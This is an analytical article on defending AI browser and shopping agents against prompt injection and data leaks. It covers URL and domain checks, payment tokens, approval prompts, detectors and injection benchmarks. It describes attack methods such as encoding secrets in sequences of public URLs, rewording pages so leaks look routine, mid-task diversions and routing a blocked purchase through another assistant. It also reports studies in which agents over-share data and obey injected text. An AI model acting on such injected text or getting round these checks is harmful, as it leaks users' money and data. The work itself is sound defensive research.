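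For the kettle agent, this would allow a shop's ordinary product page but stop an address ending in the user's balance. It would also stop some useful links. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car-search link containing the user's home city, which is personal information that the search site needs. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then requires confirmation before opening any links to them.

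OpenAI calls the wider system Safe Url and says it either shows the user what the agent would send or blocks the request. OpenAI applied it to page visits in Atlas and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent.

OpenAI claims only that these safeguards stop the agent from quietly leaking data through a URL, and describes them as one layer among several. They don't make a page's contents trustworthy or cover what the agent types into a form on a public page.

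A sequence of public addresses can still carry a secret. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger says OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this. He points out that a fairly large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for every letter and digit. He suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or saving the first response and reusing it. Either would make repeated letters harder to send. However, Radware had already used a separate set of addresses for each position in the secret, so its agent didn't need to repeat one. That method takes 312 addresses for 12 choices among 26 links, and the attacker would need to get them into the index.

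Rehberger also doubts that every OpenAI product will use the check. An earlier version was missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps. An auditor should therefore test each app separately, even when the apps use the same model.

### What each repair leaves open

The four main repairs restrict different parts of the system, and each has gaps.

| Repair | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
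|---|---|---|
| Blocking remote images | Leaks when an app displays an answer or message | Links, scripts, tools and formulas that don't load images |
| Loading only addresses already known to be public | Addresses with the user's data written into them | Choices among public addresses, and forms on public pages |
| Refusing links found on fetched pages | Letter-by-letter leaks through an attacker's site | Addresses from search results and the user's messages |
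| Allowing only listed domains | Direct requests to an attacker's own server | Redirects, and listed sites where an attacker can collect data |

Most agents can work without displaying images from unknown servers, so blocking those images causes little disruption. Microsoft blocked them in Bing Chat in May 2023, after Rehberger reported the problem. It used a content security policy, which lists the sources a page may load content from. For spreadsheets, PromptArmor recommends that administrators restrict every kind of content that can make an outside request, not just the IMAGE formula.

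Anthropic closed Paul's route by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This limits a shopping agent more, because it can't follow a link from a list of kettles to a particular kettle. OpenAI chose a narrower restriction after ZombieAgent. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*, it limited the opening of links from emails, except those in a well-known public index.

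Developers who use Anthropic's fetching tool in their own products have to check what text their application puts in the user's message. Willison noted in September 2025 that the tool accepted web addresses from user messages, and that many applications paste untrusted text into those messages. The tool could then treat an attacker's address as one the user had supplied.

A closed list of domains gives the strongest result in the experiments. Rahman and Kim report a leak rate of 0% with one, but this follows directly from the rule, because their agent had no legitimate reason to send the secret anywhere and the list blocked every destination the attacker wanted. They acknowledge that data which must go to one site but not another is a harder case, and a shopper's card number falls into this category. Lan and colleagues also found that domain lists and checks on the whole redirect chain were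 much more effective than prompt instructions.

Real lists have failed because of what was on them. Superhuman's rule allowed Google's documents domain, where the attacker had a form. Willison records three more cases:

- **Claude Cowork**, Anthropic's office agent, could contact Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that injected text could make it upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.
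- **Antigravity**, Google's programming tool, allowed a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests.
- **Salesforce's AgentForce** allowed images from a domain that Salesforce had let expire. Researchers registered it and received customer data there.

For each domain on an allowlist, an auditor should ask who can receive data there, whether the site forwards visitors elsewhere, and who owns it now. A domain where any customer can open an account is unsafe to allow unless the software also checks which account receives the data.

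How much this restricts the agent depends on its job. An agent that edits company accounts may need no outside addresses, so its owner can block them all and import benchmark figures separately. A shopping agent can't rely on a fixed list of allowed addresses, so it needs each address checked individually.

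## Limiting what the agent can see, reach and do alone

A shopping agent has to send a shop a card number, or something that works like one, so blocking outbound channels can't protect everything the agent knows. The agent's developer can also give an attacker less to steal by keeping secrets out of the context and blocking its access to accounts the task doesn't need. The software can ask the user to approve any risky actions that remain.

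### Filling in secrets outside the model

An agent can complete a login or payment form without reading the secret that goes in it. The model outputs an action such as "fill the saved card into field 7", and a password manager or payment service puts the number on the page. The next snapshot should show the model only that field 7 is full, or at most the card's last four digits. If a hostile review then contains an instruction to send the card number elsewhere, the agent can't follow it, because the number isn't in its context.

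This works only if the harness also hides the value after filling it in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords displayed as dots. In such a browser, the model can read the password as soon as the password manager fills it in. An auditor should check the recorded snapshots for the secret, including those taken after the fill.

The software that fills in forms can also check the destination. A password manager stores each login with its site's address and can refuse to fill it in anywhere else, which keeps the login from a fake page even if the model misidentifies the page as genuine. This check doesn't work for a card number at an unfamiliar shop, because the password manager has no stored address to compare.

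The agent also mustn't be able to operate the password manager. Zenity's theft of 1Password passwords through Comet worked because the agent could open the user's unlocked vault. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* reports that the agent could also change the master password, which would lock the user out. Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* reports that the attack needed no flaw in the password manager, because the agent used access the user already had. A safer design lets the agent ask for a password to be filled in, but not open the vault or change its settings.

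### Replacing the card number

Even if the model never sees the card number, the shop receives it, and a fake shop could use it elsewhere. Payment companies are trying to prevent this with tokens that replace the card number and work only under set conditions.

*Process payment credentials from an agent*, by the payment company Stripe, describes one such token, which is in private preview. The agent's operator stores the user's card with Stripe and creates a token for one seller, with a currency, an expiry time and a maximum amount that should match the total price. The seller can charge the token but never receives the full card number, and the operator can revoke the token at any time. According to Lago, a billing-software company whose product accepts these tokens, Stripe rejects a payment if the token has expired or reached its limit.

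The operator still has to collect the card details once. If the user types them into the chat, they enter the agent's context, where the token doesn't protect them.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds proof that the user authorised the purchase. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed the agent to buy and how it may pay. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

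If the user is present to approve a £54 kettle, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the purchase as follows:

1. The agent chooses the kettle, and the shop sends back a signed checkout containing the order.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the companies handling the money. Both include a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order.
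3. A "trusted surface" shows the order and payment to the user, who approves and signs them. This screen must run on ordinary software, without a language model.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The provider verifies it and returns a payment credential.
5. The agent gives the shop this credential and the checkout mandate. The shop checks that the hash matches its own order.
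6. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential covers this checkout, takes the payment and issues a receipt.

AP2 requires ordinary code to carry out all the checks because the shopping agent could itself act as an attacker. If injected text makes the agent swap the kettle for a television after the user has signed, the hash no longer matches and the shop must reject the order. The signed mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence if the user later disputes the payment.

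The user can instead let the agent buy on its own. They sign "open" mandates that set limits, such as a kettle for under £60, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that the open mandates can limit the budget and the payment method. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies a mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

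The protocol forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate for another order unless the first order was rejected. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, the component an attacker would try to control. A buyer should ask whether the credential provider also rejects a second order under the same mandate.

### What the card networks offer

Mastercard and Visa are developing their own tokens. Mastercard's agent token fits the card fields on existing checkout pages, so shops don't need a new form. A separate Mastercard framework, Verifiable Intent, gives banks and shops a signed record of what the user approved. Kaushik says it works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it. Visa has its Trusted Agent Protocol, and Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* reports that both networks are working with the payments company Ant International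 on common ways to identify agents.

OpenAI has joined several of these efforts. It worked with Stripe to develop the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases through an agent. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), OpenAI also co-chairs a FIDO group on agent login, while Mastercard and Visa chair the group on payments. In autumn 2026, Mastercard announced a partnership with OpenAI that includes its agent payments.

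These schemes are still at an early stage. In The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's chief executive says the market is in its "early days" and volumes aren't yet significant. Visa's November 2026 announcement, carried in Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*, is about more than 140 participants preparing for and testing agent payments. Shopping agents will therefore still encounter many shops that accept only ordinary cards.

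A one-time virtual card number might be a good substitute at those shops. Mastercard doesn't support that approach and regards it as a bridge to full tokens, but it also hopes to charge for new uses of its tokens, so its preference isn't strong evidence that virtual cards are less safe.

### What a thief could do with a token

The table compares a stolen card number with the credentials described above.

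| Credential | Limits | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | The bank's fraud checks and the card's credit limit | Try it at any shop until the user cancels the card |
| Stripe token | One seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Charge up to the maximum, if the thief is the named seller |
| AP2 credential, user present | One order that the user approved | Take the payment and never deliver the goods |
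| AP2 mandate, user absent | The user's limits, the agent's key and an expiry time | Steer the agent into any purchase within the limits |

An outsider who steals a Stripe token can't charge it through another seller's account, but they might try to spend it on their own order at the named shop. The operator can tie the token to a particular cart, which should make this harder, but Stripe doesn't require it. AP2 does require a link to the specific order.

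Operators should also check whether a token allows further payments. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* describes a setting that lets the seller reuse the payment method when the customer is present, which isn't needed for a one-off purchase such as a kettle.

None of these credentials shows whether the seller is honest. If the agent picks a fake shop that has registered as a seller, the agent will create a valid token for it. The thief gets £54 and the user's billing details, but not a card number to use elsewhere. That's a much smaller loss, but it could happen often, since the agents in ScamWorld went ahead with 28% of the payments that scam sites requested. Tokens also don't protect a bank balance or a company's accounts.

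### Separating shopping from banking

A browser agent that reads reviews while signed in to the user's bank can open a statement at any moment. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2025) warned that a shopping site could trick Atlas into switching to an open banking tab and submitting a transfer, though they did not report testing this on a real bank.

The simplest protection is to run the shopping agent in a separate browser profile, with its own cookies and no bank or email logins. If injected text sends the agent to the bank's website, the agent gets only a login page.

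The kettle errand would then need two sessions. The first opens the bank page and checks whether the balance is at least £60. Ordinary code then passes a "yes" or "no" to the second, which does the shopping. The first session shouldn't write a free-text summary, because that could include the balance. The shopping session can't open the inbox to find the order confirmation, so the user would have to file that email or start another session for it. It also can't fetch a login code from the inbox, so it will sometimes have to stop and ask the user.

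A shopping profile needs its own browsing history and agent memory as well as its own cookies. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes planting false entries in a browser's history, which agents later treated as facts about the user. The same method made the agent in Microsoft's Edge leak the user's whole private browsing history.

Companies can also keep the agent off particular sites. Expert Insights reports that Perplexity now lets administrators disable its agent on sensitive domains. An administrator could list the company's bank and accounting system, but the agent could still use any financial site they forgot to list.

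### A barrier around local files

A downloaded bank statement stays on the user's computer after they sign out of the bank. Zenity showed that Comet's agent could reach such files. In its demonstration, the user asks the agent to accept a meeting invitation that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them to the attacker's site, where further instructions make it read files on the computer and send out their contents while loading a page.

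Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. Its research arm, Zenity Labs, says that Perplexity rated the flaw critical and added code to the browser that stopped the agent from opening local files, whatever the prompt. Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the original attack no longer worked.

A block of this kind is more dependable than telling the model to stay away from files, because injected text can't change the block's rules. Zenity still got past this one twice, using forms of address that it didn't cover, because the agent itself could still open files. Running the agent under a computer account that has no permission to read the user's documents would remove that ability.

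The same goes for programs on the user's computer that open in a browser, such as tools for managing a database. Edge restricted its agent's access to these, but Zenity got around the restriction and made the agent corrupt a database. A finance team's agent could therefore reach records that aren't on the web.

### What an approval request must show

Some actions are part of the task but too risky for the agent to take alone. Before a payment, the user needs to see who will receive it, what data the agent will send and how much it will cost. A prompt such as "Pay £54 to kettles.example with the card ending 4417, for delivery to your home address" lets the user check these details, unlike "Continue with checkout?"

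Ordinary software should build the approval request from the action the agent is about to take, because an attacker who controls the model can also influence any description it writes. Claude for Excel's "Add visualization" request was accurate but left out the address that would receive the data. AP2's trusted surface avoids both problems because it uses no language model and the user's signature covers only the order displayed.

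Approval also has to cover every way of taking the action. ChatGPT's extension for Google Sheets ran a script even though the user had switched off automatic edits. Zenity took over accounts through Claude's Chrome extension while it was in "ask before acting" mode. The user had asked only for a summary of an inbox containing one malicious email. Zenity doesn't say whether the extension failed to ask or the user approved misleading requests. A developer would need to know which happened, because clearer wording can't help if no request appears.

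OpenAI's concern that frequent warnings teach people to click through them is plausible, and it's a good reason to save approval requests for actions such as payments, new recipients and changed delivery addresses. But OpenAI gives no figure for how many people would miss a wrong recipient, and Zenity's demonstrations don't measure how carefully people read the requests. A developer could measure this by changing the recipient in some test requests and counting how many people still approve them.

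### The purchase that another agent completed

Approval can fail even when the agent's own controls work. In August 2026, Zenity presented an attack on a browser signed in to Amazon. Injected text made the Atlas agent put a tablet in the cart and add the attacker's delivery address. Atlas's safety measures stopped the agent from completing the purchase. The agent then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did so using the victim's card.

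Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the attacker didn't have to inject a prompt into Rufus or manipulate it in any other way. Rufus received an ordinary request from a browser signed in to the customer's account. The attacker didn't learn the card number, so this was a theft of money and goods rather than a leak of financial data.

OpenAI had restricted what its agent could do at the checkout, but the agent could still send messages to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. An approval rule is harder to avoid if the company taking the payment enforces it. For example, Amazon could ask the customer to confirm any order to a new address, regardless of which assistant or browser was used to place it. Separate sessions wouldn't have helped much, because the attack needed only the Amazon account, which a shopping agent may legitimately use.

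Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), and OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas. Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and that they now also apply to browsing in the ChatGPT app. The test doesn't show whether the ChatGPT app could get Alexa to complete a purchase in the same way.

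### When the agent looks for withheld data

Data minimisation means using only the personal data that a task needs. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) is an early benchmark that tests whether agents use sensitive information only when necessary during simulated web tasks. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude often used sensitive information they didn't need, though without malicious intent. A privacy prompt reduced the leakage. Observing agents as they worked also gave a more realistic picture than asking the models questions about privacy.

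A user might respond by giving the agent less information. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the agent can still look up what the user leaves out. Suppose the user wants to return the kettle and provides its name, the purchase date and the reason. The shop's form also requires an order number, so the agent opens the user's order history to find it. This puts addresses, payment records and the names of other household members in the agent's context. The form also has optional fields for extra details that would supposedly speed up the return, so the agent fills those in too.

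In the paper's notation, *L* is the set of sources the user authorised for the task, and *H* is a set of more sensitive sources that the agent can still reach. The attack works only if the form requests a field *g* that is in *H* but not in *L*. The attacker runs the website and writes its form, which contains no injected instructions.

The researchers built four tasks: a product return, a travel booking, a job application and a medical form. They tested three agent frameworks with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running each combination ten times. An agent broke the rules if it submitted sensitive information beyond the fields the task required. This is a strict standard, since some users would willingly fill in an optional field.

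Cheong and colleagues report an average unauthorised disclosure of about 37%. This figure combines two scores, 36.2% for the user's own data and 38.6% for other people's. The scores measure how much sensitive material the agents disclosed in completed tasks, so the average isn't a leak rate. The first score also gives more weight to more sensitive data. The last column of the table shows a figure closer to a leak rate, calculated using the paper's completion rates.

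| Condition | Tasks completed | Completed without disclosure | Completed tasks with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile form, user supplied every required field | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
| Hostile form, one field missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |
| Field missing, mild privacy advice | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
| Field missing, explicit restrictions | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

When a field was left out, agents completed fewer tasks, and a larger share of the completed tasks involved a disclosure. Tasks completed without a disclosure fell from 31% to 10% of all runs, while tasks completed with one rose only from 28% to 31%.

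Explicitly telling the agent which sources it could open and to leave unavailable fields blank reduced disclosures, but it also reduced task completion. How much completion fell is unclear, because the paper gives the rate without restrictions as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another. Its introduction also states that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under the restrictions, but its results imply 22%.

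### Was missing information the main cause?

Cheong and colleagues call the missing field the primary driver of disclosure. The product returns support this. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for over-sharing the user's data rose from 0% to 58.1% when a field was missing. In the job applications, however, three of the six models invented an email address instead of looking for one, and disclosed nothing sensitive. In the travel bookings, several models disclosed more when the user had supplied everything, apparently because they attended more to the form's optional questions when they had no missing field to deal with.

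The form's wording alone had a large effect. In a separate test, the agents could use all the ordinary account records, so no information was missing. Rewording the return form raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's over-sharing score from 2.6% to 91.9%, and GPT-5.4's from 0% to 85.8%. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Mini stayed at 0%, but they completed only 10% to 60% of these returns, so a low score can mean that an agent failed before it had much chance to over-share.

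When the form was honest and the user had supplied every required field, agents completed 83.3% of tasks with no unauthorised disclosure. Giving an agent all the information a task needs and nothing more is therefore worthwhile, but it isn't a full defence, because a hostile site can always add a question the user didn't expect.

The researchers conclude that data minimisation and least privilege (giving software only the access it needs) are necessary but not sufficient, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it didn't test removing access. In every condition, the agents could still open the sensitive sources, even when explicitly instructed not to. An agent in a separate session, with no login to the order history, couldn't have copied it into the form. It might have invented an order number or failed the task, so it also needs a way to ask the user for a missing field.

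### Checking the form before it goes

Cheong and colleagues also tested a check that runs when the agent submits a form. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each field with the information the user supplied and clears any optional field that contains something else. Across three models and the four tasks, the check cut the over-sharing score from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's data and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's data. The completion rate stayed at 65% because the check never changes a required field.

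Because of that exception, the check let through sensitive details that GPT-5.4 sometimes put in required fields. The site's owner also decides which fields are required, so a hostile shop could mark its question about the user's bank balance as required. The researchers didn't test this attack. A stronger check would set what each kind of site may receive without relying on the site's form.

The researchers argue that asking a person to approve the finished form comes too late, because the agent has already opened the sensitive records and the user sees a form that looks complete. An attentive user could still delete the extra details before submitting it, but that may not help on a hostile page, where scripts can read a field as soon as the agent fills it in. The check, whether by software or by the user, has to happen before the agent types anything.

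## Judging what model training and injection detectors add

An agent with limited access can leak less, but it may still follow instructions it reads on a page. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to ignore them and by running separate detectors that screen what the agent reads or does. They also publish how often attacks succeed, but these rates are easy to misread because they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can revise the attack, and which safeguards are on.

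### How training ranks instructions

A model can learn to rank instructions by their source, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. The developer's system prompt comes first and the user's request second. Text returned by tools, including web pages, counts only as information, so the model should not follow instructions in it.

SecAlign, a published training method, uses pairs of answers to a prompt that contains a user's request and a document with an injected instruction. One answer does what the user asked, and the other follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. For the kettle agent, the preferred answer would compare the kettles, and the rejected one would send the card number to an address given in a review.

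OpenAI also uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI trains Astra to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system prompt, and 3.77% of indirect ones. Astra failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 0.21% of indirect ones.

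Page text is probably the harder case because an agent can't ignore every instruction on a page. A real shop's checkout page is full of instructions the agent has to follow. Astra's low rates also come from tests built on GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI trained it against, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

### Where detectors look

A detector can screen a page before the model acts on it, or the action the model proposes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes both. The "probes" inspect each tool result, such as a page or an email, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the two.

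On the kettle errand, a probe might flag the hostile review. If it missed the review, the classifier could still stop the agent from sending the card number to an unfamiliar address. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both. The two work best together if they miss different attacks. On a fake shop with no injected text, only the classifier can help.

Injection detectors vary so much in how well they work that a buyer learns little from hearing that a product has one. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, the probes cut the rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight out of 14. In an earlier post on browser use, Anthropic reported that its original safeguards cut the rate for Claude Opus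 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones brought it down to 1.4%.

### The published rates

The table lists developers' results for recent models. The Gray Swan benchmark, named after the security company that made it, covers coding, computer use and tool use instead of browsing alone.

| Test and model | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
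| Anthropic's browser test, Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | Yes, according to Anthropic | Off | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Anthropic's browser test, Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | Yes, according to Anthropic | Auto mode | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Anthropic's browser test, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 per scenario | Yes, according to Anthropic | Off | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios |
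| Anthropic's browser test, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 per scenario | Yes, according to Anthropic | Auto mode | 0.08% of attempts, 1 of 129 scenarios |
| Anthropic's earlier browser test, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | Yes | Improved safeguards | 1.4% of attacks |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 5 | 15 per scenario | No, fixed attacks | Off | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | 15 per scenario | No, fixed attacks | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
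| OpenAI's GPT-Red test, GPT-6 Astra | Average per attempt | Automated attacker, adaptation not stated | Not stated | 0.21% of attempts |

The Opus 5 and 4.8 browser results are for models that reason before acting. Professional red-teamers supplied the injections. Anthropic calls this test adaptive but doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against Opus 5 itself. Claude Cowork, the office agent Anthropic tested, always runs at least the probes, so nobody can use the setup in the "off" rows. Anthropic gives no browser rate for probes without the action classifier, so the table doesn't cover customers who leave auto mode off.

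The two Gray Swan rows aren't directly comparable because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI used 1,810 from a longer period. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Since results for the same model can differ by seven points, the gap between 2.0% and 8.5% doesn't show which of the two newer models is safer.

Attack success also depends on the kind of task, so a coding test is weak evidence of how well a shopping agent resists attacks. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

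Google is missing from the table. A comparison by VentureBeat, made when Anthropic's newest system card was for Opus 4.8, found no published injection benchmark for Gemini 3.x. The lack of a benchmark doesn't mean Google's defences are weak. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity's researchers could get Chrome with Gemini to open a malicious address only by splitting it into pieces for Gemini to reassemble. But PromptArmor says its own benchmark of office tasks (such as analysing a bond portfolio), *FrontierBreach*, includes successful attacks on models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

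### How a low rate grows

An attack's success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The formula then gives:

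- for 10 attempts, 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%
- for 100 attempts, 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The formula overestimates them because it treats each attempt as independent. In practice, a model that has resisted several attacks in one situation is more likely to resist the next one in that situation.

Anthropic's browser results for Opus 5 show the same pattern more clearly. If every attempt had independently had a 3.70% chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. Only 11 had any, so about 43% of the attempts in those 11 must have succeeded. A buyer can't tell from the 3.70% average whether their own agent's work resembles one of those scenarios.

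As with LoginTrap, each visit by a different user's agent gives the attacker another attempt.

### When the model is busy with a task

A model may miss an injected request that it could recognise if asked to look. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim gave an agent an invented secret and a policy against disclosing it, then asked it to summarise a web page. GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 200 runs with openly worded injections.

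They then rewrote the pages so that sending the secret looked like a routine technical step, such as filling in a value a request needed. Across eight pages, including one that kept the plain wording for comparison, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of 160 runs. An identical repeat gave 31.9%, so the exact rate is unstable, but two of the pages got the secret in every run of the original test.

The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, as a detector and asked it only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged the pages with such instructions in all 80 checks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. When GPT-4o mini was the agent summarising the pages, it had leaked the secret in 62.5% of runs. The model could evidently recognise these instructions, but often didn't while working on another task.

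The detector also had the advantage of a prompt that listed what to look for. When Rahman and Kim added a similar list to GPT-4o's confidentiality policy, the model's leak rate fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 runs. But this depended on a phrase forbidding disclosure "in any form". With only the specific behaviours listed, the rate was 48.8%. A developer who relies on such a policy can't be sure that its wording will cover new attacks.

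The page's wording also mattered. Requests that called the secret a credential, such as a key, failed to obtain it. Rahman and Kim infer that the page's vocabulary triggered the model's caution more than its policy did. An attacker who wants a card number might therefore avoid using that term, although Rahman and Kim didn't test financial data.

These results are limited because GPT-4o and the small open models in the study are old, each run allowed the agent only one decision, and the secret had no legitimate use. The detector's perfect score is an upper bound, since the researchers wrote its prompt for this kind of attack and nobody tried to hide the injections from it. The malicious pages failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, though they worked on the model when accessed through the API. The researchers couldn't tell what stopped them, and 48 trials are too few to rule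 out a success rate of up to 7.4%.

In a test on a small Llama model, SecAlign training stopped the kind of injection it was designed for but didn't stop leaks from reworded pages. The agent obeyed the first kind in all 20 runs without SecAlign and in none with it. On the reworded pages, it leaked the secret in 32.5% of runs with SecAlign and 21.2% without it. The results vary too much between runs to show that SecAlign made leaks more likely, and its makers trained it for answering text, not for operating tools. Still, a defence that works against familiar wording may not protect an agent from a request that looks like part of its job.

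### Attacks in the middle of a task

Many injections try to replace the user's task, so the user may notice that the agent hasn't done what they asked. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that divert the agent partway through and then send it back to finish the user's task.

The attacker places text at up to three points along the agent's route. The early text looks like navigation help and mentions nothing harmful. Later text presents the attacker's goal as a step the agent must complete before it can continue. The final text is an instruction to carry out that step and then return to the user's task.

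The tests used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus on simulated websites and file systems. In the longest website tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's in 47.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. In those runs, the user would have received the expected result and had little reason to check what else the agent had done. In the file tasks, which involved finding and leaking sensitive files, the attack succeeded 25% of the time with one attempt and 55% with three.

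The table shows the results of adding defences. The website columns cover the longest tasks on a copy of GitLab, a site for storing software code. All figures are for single attempts.

| Defence | Websites: attack completed | Websites: user's task completed | Files: attack completed | Files: user's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 75.0% | 25% | 40% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 29.2% | 58.3% | 20% | 65% |
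| Warning at every step | 12.5% | 58.3% | 0% | 25% |
| User's goal repeated at every step | 12.5% | 50.0% | 5% | 25% |
| Suspicious text removed after a quick check | 4.2% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| All text screened and suspicious parts removed | 4.2% | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that defences reduce the attack only by severely sacrificing usability holds for filtering in the file tasks, where the agent completed nothing for the user, but seems too strong for the websites. There, full screening cut successful attacks by 62.5 percentage points and the user's completed tasks by about 17. Many buyers would accept that, especially as all these runs were on hostile sites. The table doesn't show how many tasks the filters would spoil on honest sites, and the percentages imply only 24 website tasks and 20 file tasks.

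Attacks succeeded more often as tasks grew longer. The researchers attribute this partly to inertia, as the agent became more likely to continue on its existing path. They also argue that its judgement got worse, but the evidence for that is mixed. The agent became worse at confirming that a path was correct but better at recognising a wrong one. Either way, a detector that runs only at checkout would miss the text that had led the agent there.

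### Attackers who study the defence

The attackers in these two experiments didn't revise their text to get past a particular detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found that stronger adaptive attacks defeat many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. An adaptive attacker tries something, sees how the defence responds and adjusts the attack. A defence can therefore score well against a fixed set of old attacks and still fail against someone who has studied it. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

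Developers reply that imperfect defences are still useful. Anthropic says its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can optimise against the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target agent is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. OpenAI also treats training as one layer of defence. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) describes an update to Atlas that combined a newly trained model with stronger safeguards, but OpenAI warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

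Rahman and Kim's results partly support the argument about cost. They wrote 13 pages with new pretexts, and none worked in 130 runs. But once they had a page that worked, three rewordings of it gave about a 96% chance that at least one would succeed. Finding a working attack may take skill, but less skilled people can then copy it.

The argument about repeated attempts is weaker for products anyone can buy. An attacker can open an account, test attacks on their own copy of the agent and publish only one that works. Each victim's agent might then read the page just once, so a monitor would have no series of failed attempts to detect. Developers can retrain the model and update the detectors in response, so both are worth keeping, but the attacker may succeed in the meantime.

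### What a buyer can infer

A published injection rate is the share of attacks in a test that succeeded against a particular configuration, and it is most useful for comparing models within that test. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5% and Opus 5 had a rate of 3.70%. The scenarios, number of attempts and software were the same, so this is good evidence that the newer model resists these attacks better. The rate was even lower for Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.93%, but it was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5, so a buyer should look up the exact model instead of relying on the developer's name.

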